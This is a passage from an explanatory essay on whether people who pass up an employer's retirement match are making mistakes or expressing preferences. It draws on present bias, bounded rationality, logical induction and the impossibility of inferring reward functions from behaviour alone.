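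Even if she then signed up, that would not prove she had been unaware of the match. Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, ran an experiment that set the value of each feature of the options, so he knew what participants should want. Telling them the value of a desirable feature made them pay much more attention to it, even when they already knew that value. A letter about the match could likewise work by reminding employees of something they already knew.

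Inattention is a less plausible cause if the explanation has little effect, as in the survey at one of the seven companies. Some employees there may have skimmed the explanation, but those who read it and still did not contribute must have had some other obstacle.

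## Agents that mean to act and put it off

An employee may understand her employer's match, want the money and intend to fill in the form, yet never do it because every payday she would rather wait until the next one. Economists usually explain such delay by present bias, which means giving immediate costs and benefits extra weight relative to all later ones.

### Present bias

The standard model adds one number to ordinary discounting. At time t, the agent values her prospects as

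u(t) + bδ × u(t + 1) + bδ² × u(t + 2) + bδ³ × u(t + 3) + …

The ordinary discount factor δ reduces an outcome's value by the same proportion for each further period of delay, while the present-bias weight b reduces the value of all future outcomes equally. Economists usually call this weight β, but b avoids confusion with the rationality parameter. An agent with b = 1 is time-consistent, meaning she sticks to her plans unless she learns something new.

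An agent with a lower b changes her mind as time passes. Suppose b is 0.7 and she does not otherwise discount the future. She takes $20 today over $25 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $25 feels like $17.50. But she prefers $25 in 31 days to $20 in 30 days, because both are in the future and she discounts them by the same 30%. When the thirtieth day comes, she prefers the $20.

David Laibson, one of the researchers who studied the missed matches, applied this model to saving in 1997. Two years later, O'Donoghue and Rabin used it in *Doing It Now or Later* to study someone who has to do a task once. In their model, a sophisticated person foresees her own future bias and a naive person does not. Naive people put off tasks that require effort now for a later benefit, and sophisticated people delay them less. With such tasks, a small bias can do severe harm only to naive people.

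### How $46 of effort can block $507

Suppose the employee is naive and has a present-bias weight of 0.7 with no other discounting. Filling in the form takes effort that she values at $46. Each payday she compares doing it today with doing it next payday:

| When she fills in the form | Effort, as it feels today | Lost match, as it feels today | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $46.00 | $0 | $46.00 |
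| Next payday | $32.20 | $13.65 | $45.85 |

Waiting feels 15 cents better than filling in the form now, so she waits. She is sure she will fill it in next payday, because she expects to weigh effort and money equally by then, and another delay would lose her $19.50 and gain her nothing. But she faces the same comparison every payday and keeps waiting, and after 26 paydays she has lost $507.

More generally, if the effort is c and the match is m per payday, acting today costs her c and waiting feels like b × (c + m). She waits whenever

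c > b × m / (1 − b)

With the numbers above, this is 0.7 × $19.50 / 0.3, or $45.50. If she had to fill in the form today or lose the whole year's match, she would do it at once, because $507 in the future feels to her like about $355, far more than $46. She puts it off only because she can always do it later.

A sophisticated employee with the same bias loses very little, because she misses one payment at most. She might put the form off for one payday if she expects to fill it in then. But waiting two paydays would feel like losing $59.50, so she will not wait if she foresees another delay.

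The limit of $45.50 depends heavily on the present-bias weight. DellaVigna's 2009 survey of the field, *Psychology and Economics*, reports several estimates of this weight. The figure of 0.70 comes from a study of people who borrow heavily on credit cards while building up large retirement savings, a combination hard to explain with ordinary discounting.

| People studied | Estimated present-bias weight | Effort above which a naive employee puts off the form |
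|---|---|---|
| Low-wage workers looking for jobs | 0.40 | $13 |
| Payday-loan borrowers | 0.53 | $22 |
| Savers with credit card debt | 0.70 | $45.50 |
| High-wage workers looking for jobs | 0.89 | $158 |

These limits are only a rough guide, because most of the estimates assume that people are sophisticated. At the employee's wage, $46 is nearly three hours' pay, which is a lot for one form. If the form took her an hour and she disliked it no more than her job, a weight of 0.4 would explain her delay but a weight of 0.7 would not.

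Paydays also help her by acting as small deadlines. If her employer credited the match daily, at about $1.39 a day, a naive employee with a weight of 0.7 would put off any task that cost her more than $3.25, or 12 minutes' pay.

### What a time-consistent agent would have to dislike

A time-consistent employee gains nothing by waiting, because the form takes $46 of effort on either date and the delay costs $19.50, so she fills it in at once or not at all. If she never does, the analyst must again infer that she dislikes filling it in more than she values all the match she would ever receive, which is $507 for one more year of work or $2,028 for four. If the true figure is $46, the analyst has overestimated her dislike of the form at least 11-fold with one year left and 44-fold with four.

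DellaVigna considers a company where the employer's match was worth about $1,200 a year to an employee on average pay, who could enrol by phone or with a written form. He finds it hard to imagine that enrolling could take $1,200 worth of effort. He also doubts that forgetfulness alone explains long delays, because someone who knew she was likely to forget would sign up immediately. To keep putting it off, she would also have to be overconfident about her memory.

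Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2011), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, fitted several models to employees' contributions. To explain why so many stay at the default rate, the conventional model needs an average cost of opting out that runs to thousands of dollars. In their model of naive present bias, a worker behaves as if the effort were multiplied by

(1/b − κ) / (1 − κ)

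where κ, between 0 and 1, measures how far she counts on making the change soon anyway. If b is 0.7, the multiplier is 1.4 for a sophisticated worker with a κ of 0, 5.3 for a κ of 0.9, and about 44 for a κ of 0.99. The last of these would make $46 of effort look like about $2,000.

But Bernheim and colleagues conclude that the data seem to fit anchoring better, in which the default rate itself pulls workers' choices towards it. Bisin and Hyndman (2019) also point out that waiting may be optimal when the cost of effort changes over time. If the form would cost the employee $60 of effort in a busy week and $30 a fortnight later, she saves $30 by waiting and loses only $19.50. But to explain 26 misses this way, the analyst would have to assume that the next payday always looked that much easier.

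The evidence on naivety is mixed. DellaVigna describes a study of three American health clubs, where members who paid by the month went only 4.4 times a month on average. They paid about $17 a visit when they could have paid $10, and survey evidence suggests they had overestimated how often they would go. But in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, Cerrone and Lades (2017) classified participants by type, had them do a task on one of three dates, and found that the sophisticated participants did it significantly later than the naive ones, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

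The economist David Freeman shows how an analyst could use behaviour to distinguish naive people from sophisticated ones. An extra opportunity to do the task can make a naive person finish even later, because it gives her another date on which she expects to do it. It can make a sophisticated person finish earlier, because she foresees that she would otherwise be tempted to wait for it. The employee's record doesn't allow this comparison, since she had the same opportunities all year.

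### The cost of switching health plans

Many people also stay in a health plan after a better one becomes available, and it is hard to tell whether they do so from inertia or because they like the plan they have. In *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets*, Handel (2014) describes how he separated the two explanations using six years of data on about 8,000 employees of a large American firm.

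Midway through the period, the firm replaced most of its plans and made everyone choose again, so that year's choices showed what employees preferred when they could not just stay put. The next year, premiums changed substantially, and comprehensive cover became $2,000 more expensive relative to the alternatives. Employees who joined that year were much less likely to choose it than those who had joined the year before, many of whom already had it and could keep it by doing nothing. The two groups were almost identical demographically, so different tastes are unlikely to explain the gap.

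Handel estimated that inertia led employees to forgo $2,032 a year on average. He attributes the inertia either to people not reconsidering their choice each year or to a cost of switching itself. A model that assumes perfect optimisation would allow only the second explanation, and would need a switching cost of roughly that size.

Naive present bias does not easily explain this figure either. If the next chance to switch is a year away, an employee with a weight of 0.7 would put off switching only if the effort exceeded 0.7 × $2,032 / 0.3, or about $4,741. It seems more likely that employees failed to notice that premiums had changed.

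Handel warns that reducing inertia could harm employees as a group. Healthy people would leave the comprehensive plan, its premiums would rise, and more people would leave. He estimates that cutting inertia by three quarters would reduce welfare by the equivalent of 8 per cent of premiums. A later study of California's insurance exchange, *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance*, also finds that inertia keeps some healthy people in comprehensive plans. But it estimates that eliminating inertia would lower average premiums by 13.2 per cent, because insurers would lose market power.

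### Inferring preferences from a path

Evans and colleagues built a program that allows for temptation by including it in the choice model. Their simulated agents choose by the logit rule, may hold false beliefs, and may discount the future hyperbolically. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies a reward d steps away by 1 / (1 + kd), where k sets how steeply rewards lose value with distance. Like present bias, it makes agents change their minds as a reward gets closer.

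The agents walk across a grid to find lunch. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop she passes on the way. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 on arrival and −3 afterwards, and lunch at the café is worth nothing on arrival and 8 afterwards. Alice starts three steps from the doughnut shop and five from the café:

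| | Doughnut shop | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Value without discounting | 3 | 8 |
| Value to Alice at the start | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Value to Alice one step from the doughnut shop | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The program infers from Alice's path that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut. Beth's path is more ambiguous when the program is not given her beliefs, because she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

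In another scenario, an agent goes to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program gives a 59 per cent probability that the agent prefers the café. A version that does not model time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and has to treat the café visit as an error.

Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with people's judgements. They showed 120 people one of the two paths, after earlier episodes in which the agent had gone to the café. These people gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 people, who knew nothing about the agent's tastes or beliefs, wrote their own explanations. The program and this second group agreed on the three leading explanations for each path, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. Of 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54 per cent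 thought the agent preferred the café.

That last figure has a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so it is weak evidence that most people would agree. Human judgement is also an imperfect standard, because people could make the same mistakes as the program. Evans and colleagues make finding an alternative a priority for further work.

Alice at least gives some evidence of what she meant to do by setting off towards the café, but an employee who intends to enrol next payday gives none unless she does something like download the form.

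### Advice that leaves the agent worse off

Peysakhovich (2019, *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*) shows what can happen when a program bases its advice on the wrong choice model. He simulates a dieter whose choices combine a fast, automatic system 1 and a slower, deliberate system 2. A doughnut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, while a kale smoothie is worth 0 and 1 respectively.

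System 2 makes the choice, but overriding system 1 takes effort, which lowers the value of the choice by ψ for each unit of reward that system 1 gives up. Kale is therefore worth 1 − ψ overall and the doughnut −1, so the dieter eats the doughnut if ψ is above 2. When the dieter chooses today what to eat tomorrow, this threshold is higher because system 1 discounts the future more steeply. With discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the threshold is 3.3. A dieter with a ψ of 3 would eat a doughnut today and order kale for tomorrow.

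Peysakhovich then put both snacks on a grid, with a ψ of 5. A dieter who starts in the far corner walks around the doughnut to reach the kale, but one who starts close to the doughnut eats it. A program that assumed a rational actor inferred that the dieter liked doughnuts, even when it had plenty of data and the true discount rates. If it had to choose between giving the dieter a doughnut and giving nothing, it would give the doughnut, which would make the dieter worse off.

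Programs with the right two-system model learnt that only system 1 liked doughnuts. The simulations included dieters whose system 1 anticipated being overridden later and dieters whose system 1 did not. A program with a two-system model still misjudged the dieter's tastes if it wrongly assumed that system 1 did not anticipate being overridden. A program that made the opposite mistake got the order of preferences right.

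This account of harm assumes that system 2 represents what the dieter really wants. Economists often make a similar assumption when they judge a present-biased person's welfare by her long-run plans. Bernheim and colleagues call this controversial, because people may overthink distant choices and appreciate an experience properly only when it arrives. The dispute matters little in the employee's case, because even if her feelings on payday are the right standard, a year of matching is worth $355 to her and the form costs her $46.

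### What unlimited data would leave open

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, study how much an observer could learn about such agents from perfect data. In their example, someone can buy a gym membership, then exercise, and then enjoy the benefit, with payoffs of −1, −16 and 30. She divides the second payoff by 2 and the third by 3, so the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start and looks worthwhile. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is the immediate step and only the benefit is discounted, now by 2. Exercising is then worth −16 + 15 = −1, and she would rather go home.

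If she sticks to her original plan, she buys the membership and exercises. If she is naive, she buys it but doesn't exercise. If she is sophisticated, she never buys it. The same preferences can therefore lead to three different behaviours, and the analyst has to know which type she is to infer her preferences from what she does.

Skalse and Abate prove that an analyst can fail to identify an agent's reward function even with unlimited observations of her behaviour and knowledge of her type, how she discounts and how noisy her choices are. In nearly all settings that end after a limited number of steps, at least one other reward function would produce exactly the same behaviour but imply different choices for someone who discounted consistently.

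Suppose an agent with a present-bias weight of 0.7 can do a task that takes $80 of effort today and brings her a benefit worth $100 tomorrow. The task feels like a loss of $10, since −80 + 0.7 × 100 = −10. A second agent with the same bias finds the task less tiring, at $10 of effort, but places no value on the benefit. To her, too, it feels like a loss of $10. Under the logit rule, both agents turn the task down equally often, even though without the bias the first would gain $20 by doing it and the second would still lose $10.

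The employee could resemble either of them. Her behaviour on paydays would look the same whether or not she valued the match, so an analyst who believes the employee is putting off something she wants has to assume that she values it.

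## Agents that cannot work out the gain

An employee may have read every rule of her retirement plan, want the money and feel no urge to delay, yet not see that the rules together let her get free money. Standard economic models rule this out because they assume that anyone who has the relevant facts also sees everything that follows from them.

### Putting the facts together

A conclusion can be hard to reach even when every fact behind it is simple. *Getting the Picture* (Akerlof, Holden and Li, 2026) gives the example of Mr Green, who must decide whether to sell an asset this year or next, for a gain of $400,000 either way. His other income is $100,000 this year and $200,000 next year. Each year he pays the larger of two taxes. The ordinary tax is 30 per cent of his income plus 15 per cent of any gain. The minimum tax is 25 per cent of the amount by which his income and gain together exceed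 $100,000.

| | Tax this year | Tax next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He sells this year | $100,000 (minimum tax) | $60,000 (ordinary tax) | $160,000 |
| He sells next year | $30,000 (ordinary tax) | $125,000 (minimum tax) | $155,000 |

Waiting a year to sell would save the seller $5,000. But he might notice that the ordinary tax on the gain is 15 per cent in both years, conclude that the timing makes no difference, and sell now. An analyst who assumed that the seller optimises would infer that having the money a year earlier is worth at least $5,000 to him.

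In Akerlof and colleagues' model, people can remember any number of facts but combine only a few at a time. Psychologists have estimated that people can keep about seven items in mind at once, or perhaps only four. Mr Green can get round this limit by adding his income to the gain, then subtracting $100,000, then taking 25 per cent, remembering only the latest result at each step. People in the model may also extrapolate, accepting a conclusion because it fits the few facts they have in mind, and this leads to systematic mistakes. For example, they will tend to reject an option if one fact is enough to show its drawback but it takes several to show its advantage.

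The employer match fits this description. Contributing makes the employee's pay packet $39 smaller, which she can see at once. To see the advantage, she has to combine the matching rate with her age, her vesting and her right to withdraw her own money without losing the match. If she reasons that she needs all her pay and so cannot afford to save, she will reach the same wrong answer on all 26 paydays, however much she wants the money. But the survey by Choi and colleagues counts against this as the main explanation, because contributions hardly rose even when they spelt out the conclusion for employees.

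The employee is also unlikely to discover the gain by experience. In *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences*, Ilut and Valchev (2024) model an agent who knows every relevant detail of her situation but not which action is best. She can reason about it, which takes effort, or learn from the results of her past actions. Experience covers only the actions she has taken, so an employee who has gone 26 paydays without contributing has learned nothing from them about what happens when she contributes.

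### Logical omniscience

Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent knows every consequence of what it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the digits of pi to show that ordinary probability theory depends on this assumption. If one statement implies another, the theory requires an agent to consider the second at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Because that would be a mathematical truth, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain about the digit too, even without having calculated it.

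Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish this kind of uncertainty from uncertainty about the world. Anyone with enough time can work out a digit of pi without further information, but no amount of thinking will reveal how an unseen coin landed. The employee who throws away a leaflet lacks information, like someone who has not seen the coin.

Whether an offer is an arbitrage depends on what the agent can compute. Suppose a bookmaker will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. For someone with only pencil and paper, this is a fair gamble. Someone with a laptop can calculate the digit almost at once and make a sure gain by buying the bet if it is a 7 and selling it if it is not. The person with pencil and paper may therefore turn the offer down and still want money just as much as the person with the laptop.

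People also make mistakes with much simpler logic. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, subjects read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Eighty-five per cent thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2026), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, show how such an error can lead someone to choose a dominated option. One explanation for the experiment is that people take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". Suppose someone who reads the words this way can choose between two gambles:

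| What she reads | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| "Linda is a bank teller" | $4 | $3 |
| "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" | No separate rule | $3 |
| "Linda is not a bank teller" | $2 | $1 |

The first gamble always pays $1 more. But this person does not count a feminist bank teller as "a bank teller", so if Linda is a feminist bank teller, the first gamble seems to pay $2 and the second either $3 or $1. If the person thinks this case is likely enough, she may choose the second gamble. An analyst who assumed she understood the rules would infer that she prefers less money.

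Piermont and Zuazo-Garin also propose a way to detect such errors. Someone who sees that one statement implies another will not pay extra to add the first to a bet that already pays out on the second. If she would pay more for a bet on "bank teller, or bank teller and feminist" than for a bet on "bank teller", she has missed the implication. This test works only if she wants the prize. If she did not care about it, she would be indifferent between the two bets and would appear to see every implication.

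They also allow for an agent who suddenly realises, without learning any new fact, that one statement implies another. If the employee signed up one morning without having heard anything new, the analyst would not have to conclude that her tastes had changed.

### Prices that conflict only as a group

A set of prices can allow an arbitrage even when every pair of them looks sensible. Suppose three towns, Ashby, Barton and Corby, will each be either wet or dry tomorrow. A bookmaker will buy or sell any of three bets at 80 cents each. The first pays $1 if Ashby and Barton have different weather, the second does the same for Barton and Corby, and the third for Ashby and Corby.

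With three towns and only two kinds of weather, at least two towns must match, so at most two of the bets can pay. Someone who sells all three collects $2.40 and pays out no more than $2, for a sure gain of at least 40 cents. Any two of the prices are consistent, because any two of the bets can pay together, so a trader who compared the prices only in pairs would miss this gain.

The search becomes much harder as the number of towns grows:

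| Towns | Possible bets on pairs | Possible weather patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 1,225 | About 10^15 |

A trader can also sell more of some bets than of others. To be sure of a gain, she must know the most she could have to pay out under any weather pattern. Finding that amount is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Each extra town doubles the time needed to check every pattern. So even a trader who has found a promising set of bets may be unable to confirm that the gain is certain.

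Akerlof and colleagues cite a similar result by Aragones and others, who showed in 2005 that finding regularities in a database is NP-complete, even with all the data. Such results concern the hardest cases, and many gaps are easy to find. The employee's calculation involves about six facts and takes a few minutes on paper. The difficulty of the general problem could explain why a trader missed a gap among 1,225 prices, but not why the employee misses the match.

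### Arbitrage relative to computing power

Since no real agent can find every gap, Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker standard. They treat an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. Each day, the agent sets a price for every statement in some formal language, and a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. A slow process proves theorems one by one. Traders buy and sell at the agent's prices, using strategies computable in polynomial time. The agent meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount.

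De Finetti's condition rules out every sure profit, however hard it is to find, whereas the logical induction criterion rules out only unlimited profits that a fast enough strategy could make. What counts as arbitrage therefore depends on computing power. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion and prove that its probabilities become consistent in the long run. The algorithm learns many patterns well before anyone can prove the individual cases. If it has no quick way to predict late digits of pi, it learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to each one being a 7.

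The criterion shows that an agent can reason well by a demanding standard and still set prices that contain gaps. An analyst who finds such a gap should therefore check whether the agent had the computing power to find it, and only then draw conclusions about what the agent wants.

An agent could lose $507, or $507 million, and still meet the criterion, because it rules out only unlimited profits for a trader. If the agent's prices gave away $19.50 every payday for ever, a trader could collect without limit, so the agent would eventually have to correct them, but this might take a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that their guarantees apply only in the long run and that their algorithm is impractical and uses resources inefficiently. Polynomial time is also a generous limit, since it includes strategies whose running time grows with the hundredth power of the problem's size.

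The criterion also concerns only the agent's beliefs, not its values, and the algorithm does not make decisions. The dollar profits only measure errors in the agent's probabilities, and an agent with excellent probabilities might still have no interest in money.

### The best program for a given machine

A theory of decisions has to account for the time they take. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that a perfectly rational agent would have to choose the best action at every moment, which is impossible in all but trivial settings because choosing takes time.

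Bounded optimality compares programs instead of actions. Let V(l, M, E) be the average utility of the results when machine M runs program l in a set of environments E. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher V. The best chess program for an old computer may lose many games, but no other program would do better on that computer.

One of their examples is a machine that sorts mail by reading the address on each letter. Suppose it can choose among several reading methods, where q is the average reward from using a method's answer immediately and t is the time the method takes. If there is a fixed deadline, the best program uses the method with the highest q that finishes in time. If each second costs c, the best program uses the method with the highest value of

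q − c × t

The machine may send some letters to the wrong bins even when it runs the best program for its processor, so its mistakes are poor evidence of its goal.

The same reasoning applies to rules that people follow. Suppose the employee receives 100 financial offers a year and would need an hour to work through each one. Only one of them, from her employer, would gain her anything, and it is worth $507. At her wage of $16.25 an hour, working through all of them would cost her $1,625, so a rule of ignoring them all is better, even though it loses her the $507. But if four of the offers come from her employer, a rule of reading only those four would cost $65 and leave her $442 ahead. Ignoring every offer is therefore bounded-optimal only if she could not have followed the better rule, and an analyst who does not know which rules are open to her cannot tell whether that is so.

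### Charging for thought

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply a similar idea to the human mind. They define the best mental strategy as the one with the highest expected benefit after subtracting a penalty for the time and mental effort it uses. This resembles rational inattention, but the penalty covers thinking as well as taking in information. They argue that this approach can reconcile people's impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality.

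Suppose someone might find a way to save $100 by thinking about her finances. Each hour of thought costs her $20 and gives her an even chance of finding the saving if she has not found it already. For simplicity, suppose she has to decide in advance how long to think:

| Hours of thought | Chance of finding the saving | Expected gain | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 per cent | $50.00 | $20 | $30.00 |
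| 2 | 75 per cent | $75.00 | $40 | $35.00 |
| 3 | 87.5 per cent | $87.50 | $60 | $27.50 |

She should stop after two hours, so she will miss the saving a quarter of the time. If the saving were $507, she should think for four hours and would miss it about 6 per cent of the time. *Pause before action* reports simulations in which the total benefit of thinking also rises to a peak and then falls.

Some evidence suggests that people allocate their thinking in this way. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* uses a chess engine and a large set of online games to study how long players think about each move. Their thinking times reflected the benefit of further thought, their uncertainty about that benefit, and the disadvantage of using up time on the clock. But chess players get quick feedback over many games, while the employee gets none, so she may be much worse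 at judging when a financial problem deserves an hour of her time.

As with attention, an analyst could explain any missed gain by assuming that working it out takes too much effort, so the assumed effort has to be plausible.

### Deciding how long to think

The person in the table can stop thinking at the right time only if she already knows how likely each hour is to help. Finding that out also takes thought, and so does deciding whether it is worth finding out. This is the regress objection to theories in which agents think for the optimal length of time.

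Russell and Subramanian raise a version of this problem against an earlier proposal by the statistician I. J. Good, in which an agent maximises expected utility after allowing for the time and effort of deliberation. They argue that choosing the best series of calculations for each decision is often harder than the decision itself. They propose that the designer do the optimising instead. For example, a programmer can set a chess program to look six moves ahead every time, so the program spends no time deciding how far to look. A bounded-optimal agent has to run the best program without having to work out which program is best.

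People have no programmer, but evolution might have played that role. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* defines the problem that evolution would have to solve under three theories of the mind, including resource rationality, and proves that it is intractable under each. An analyst therefore cannot assume that people's mental habits are the best their brains allow. Some habits may still be very good, but an analyst would need evidence to say so.

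The regress is a problem for an analyst who calculates how long the agent ought to think and assumes that she thinks for that long. An analyst can avoid it by estimating from the agent's behaviour how long she thinks.

### Estimating how far ahead an agent plans

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that infers goals in this way. It assumes that an agent plans a limited distance ahead, carries out that partial plan and then plans again, with a planning budget that varies at random each time. The program looks for the goal that best explains the agent's moves, given the budgets the agent might have had.

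They tested the program with videos of an agent trying to reach one of three coloured gems in a maze. Some of the gems were behind locked doors, and each key opened only one door. In one video the agent wanted the red gem but used its key on the first door without collecting two other keys, and then got stuck at the second door. The 18 people in the analysis recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although the agent could no longer reach it. The program's inferences matched theirs. A rival program that used the logit rule and assumed full planning shifted its inference towards the yellow gem, because that was the only gem the agent could still reach without a key.

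Across all 16 videos, the program's inferences correlated at 0.87 with people's judgements, the highest of any model compared. In videos where the agent only took a few false steps, models that allowed only for such slips did slightly better. A second experiment used agents that spelt words with lettered blocks. When an agent stacked "paer", people correctly inferred that it was trying to spell "pear".

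Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate the agent's inference budget along with its goals. In their example, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find, but goes to the blue star in a maze where the route to the orange star is the same length but harder to work out. A limit on how far the agent can search explains this change. The logit rule cannot explain it, because the true values of the two routes are the same as before.

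Estimating the budget could take a lot of computing, because the analyst has to predict what the agent would do with every possible budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using planning methods that can give an answer whenever they are stopped. Each step builds on the last, so a single search of 20 steps also shows what an agent would do with a budget of one step, two steps and so on.

They tested the approach on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, on a game in which one person describes a colour for another to pick out, and on human chess. They compared it with models that estimated a different parameter, such as the amount of noise in the logit rule:

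| Task | Correct predictions with an estimated budget | Correct predictions with the rival parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes, simulated agents | 44 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Colour game, pairs grouped by skill | 84.0 per cent | 83.9 per cent |
| Colour game, rounds grouped by difficulty | 82.7 per cent | 83.5 per cent |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | 44.17 per cent | 43.77 per cent |

The gains on human data are tiny, and in one case the rival did better. The estimated budgets are more informative. In chess, they were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time. In the colour game, the weakest pairs appeared to use words literally, while stronger pairs sometimes considered how the listener would interpret them.

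These results are less encouraging for an analyst who wants to know what an agent values. In the mazes, the program recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues suggest that its remaining errors came entirely from its estimates of how much the agents valued each exit. Those errors arose even though the agents' behaviour matched the program's model exactly. In chess, the researchers assumed that everyone wanted to win, so the human experiments show that an analyst can learn something about people's planning when their goal is known, which is easier than inferring both at once.

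A short planning horizon could explain the employee's behaviour. If she looks only one step ahead, she sees that contributing $39 reduces her take-home pay by $39, but not that a later withdrawal would restore her cash. A larger match would make no difference, because she does not consider the match either. She might contribute, however, if her employer paid the match into her bank account on the same day.

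### Which parts of the model to assume

The analyst has to decide which features of the agent to estimate and which to assume. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) sets out a general framework for this choice. Its choice models can have many parameters, including the agent's utility function, how it discounts the future, what it believes and how much effort its decisions take. The analyst fixes some of them as a standard of good behaviour and estimates the rest to describe the agent.

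Jarrett and colleagues want to estimate the agent's limits as well as its utility function, so that someone could compare a doctor's decisions, for example, with an ideal. In their own model, the agent maximises utility minus three penalties, one each for departing from its usual way of acting, its usual picture of how the world works, and its usual way of updating its beliefs.

An analyst who used this framework and assumed that the employee values match money as much as wages would take her 26 misses as evidence that she finds it hard to depart from her usual behaviour.

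## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

An analyst who allows for inattention, delay or difficult calculations can explain why the employee passes up money she wants. But her 26 misses are equally consistent with her optimising perfectly and not wanting the money. The analyst cannot tell which explanation is right from the employee's choices alone, even knowing what she would do in every situation she could face.

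### Planners and reward functions

Mindermann and Armstrong set out the problem by dividing an agent into a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the agent's wants into behaviour, so it contains all the agent's skill, ignorance and bias. The resulting behaviour is a policy, a complete rule for what the agent does in each situation. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then

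p(R) = π

The analyst observes π and wants to know R. Any pair of planner and reward function that produces π is compatible with the behaviour, and the employee's behaviour has many compatible pairs:

| Planner | What she wants | Why she leaves the $507 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed: puts the form off until next payday | More money | She is always about to sign up |
| Perfect: picks the option she ranks highest | To stay out of the plan | Staying out is her favourite option |
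| Perverse: picks the option she ranks lowest | To get the match | Staying out is her least favourite option |
| Inert: stays out regardless | Anything at all | Her wants make no difference |

New observations can rule out a particular row, but the analyst can always repair it by adding a preference. If the employee signs up after a colleague explains the match, the analyst can keep the perfect planner by adding that she likes joining plans that colleagues have explained to her, or keep the perverse planner by adding that she hates it. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the analyst already knows the whole policy, including what the employee would do after any explanation, to show that the problem does not come from a shortage of data.

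### The no-free-lunch theorem

Mindermann and Armstrong's basic result is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed behaviour, like the inert planner in the table, is enough to prove this. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin have made a similar argument about choices and mistakes.

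The theorem depends on allowing every conceivable planner, so an analyst who starts with a short list can still learn a good deal. The program that Evans and colleagues built to study tempted diners considered only six planners, none of them perverse, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) point out in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, a longer version of the paper. They do not criticise this, since some such restriction is unavoidable, but the researchers chose the restriction rather than inferring it from the diners' behaviour.

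A second result is that, whatever a helper does on the agent's behalf, its worst possible regret is at least half the largest regret that any course of action could produce. Regret is how far a course of action falls short of the best possible one, measured by the agent's true reward function.

Suppose the employer can pay all, half or none of the match into the employee's account without asking her, and a dollar of match money might be worth anything between plus and minus one dollar to her. The regret can reach $507 if the employer pays it all and she would rather not have it, or if the employer pays nothing and she wants it. Paying half limits the regret to $253.50 in both cases, and neither of the other options has a lower maximum.

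The proof again relies on reversing the reward function, which turns the best course of action into the worst. A course of action close to the best under one reward function is close to the worst under its reverse, so under at least one of the two it must fall short of the best by at least half the distance between best and worst. This requires the reverse of each reward function to remain possible, which the first theorem establishes. A conference reviewer of Mindermann and Armstrong's paper objected that an earlier paper, by Everitt and colleagues, had already proved the regret result for agents whose reward signal is corrupted. The reviewer thought the important contribution was the next step, which concerns simplicity.

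### Preferring the simplest pair

Scientists rarely worry about theorems of this kind. Every sunrise so far fits the theory that the sun rises daily until next Tuesday and then stops, but nobody takes that theory seriously, because it adds a needless complication. An analyst might hope to dismiss the perverse and inert planners for the same reason.

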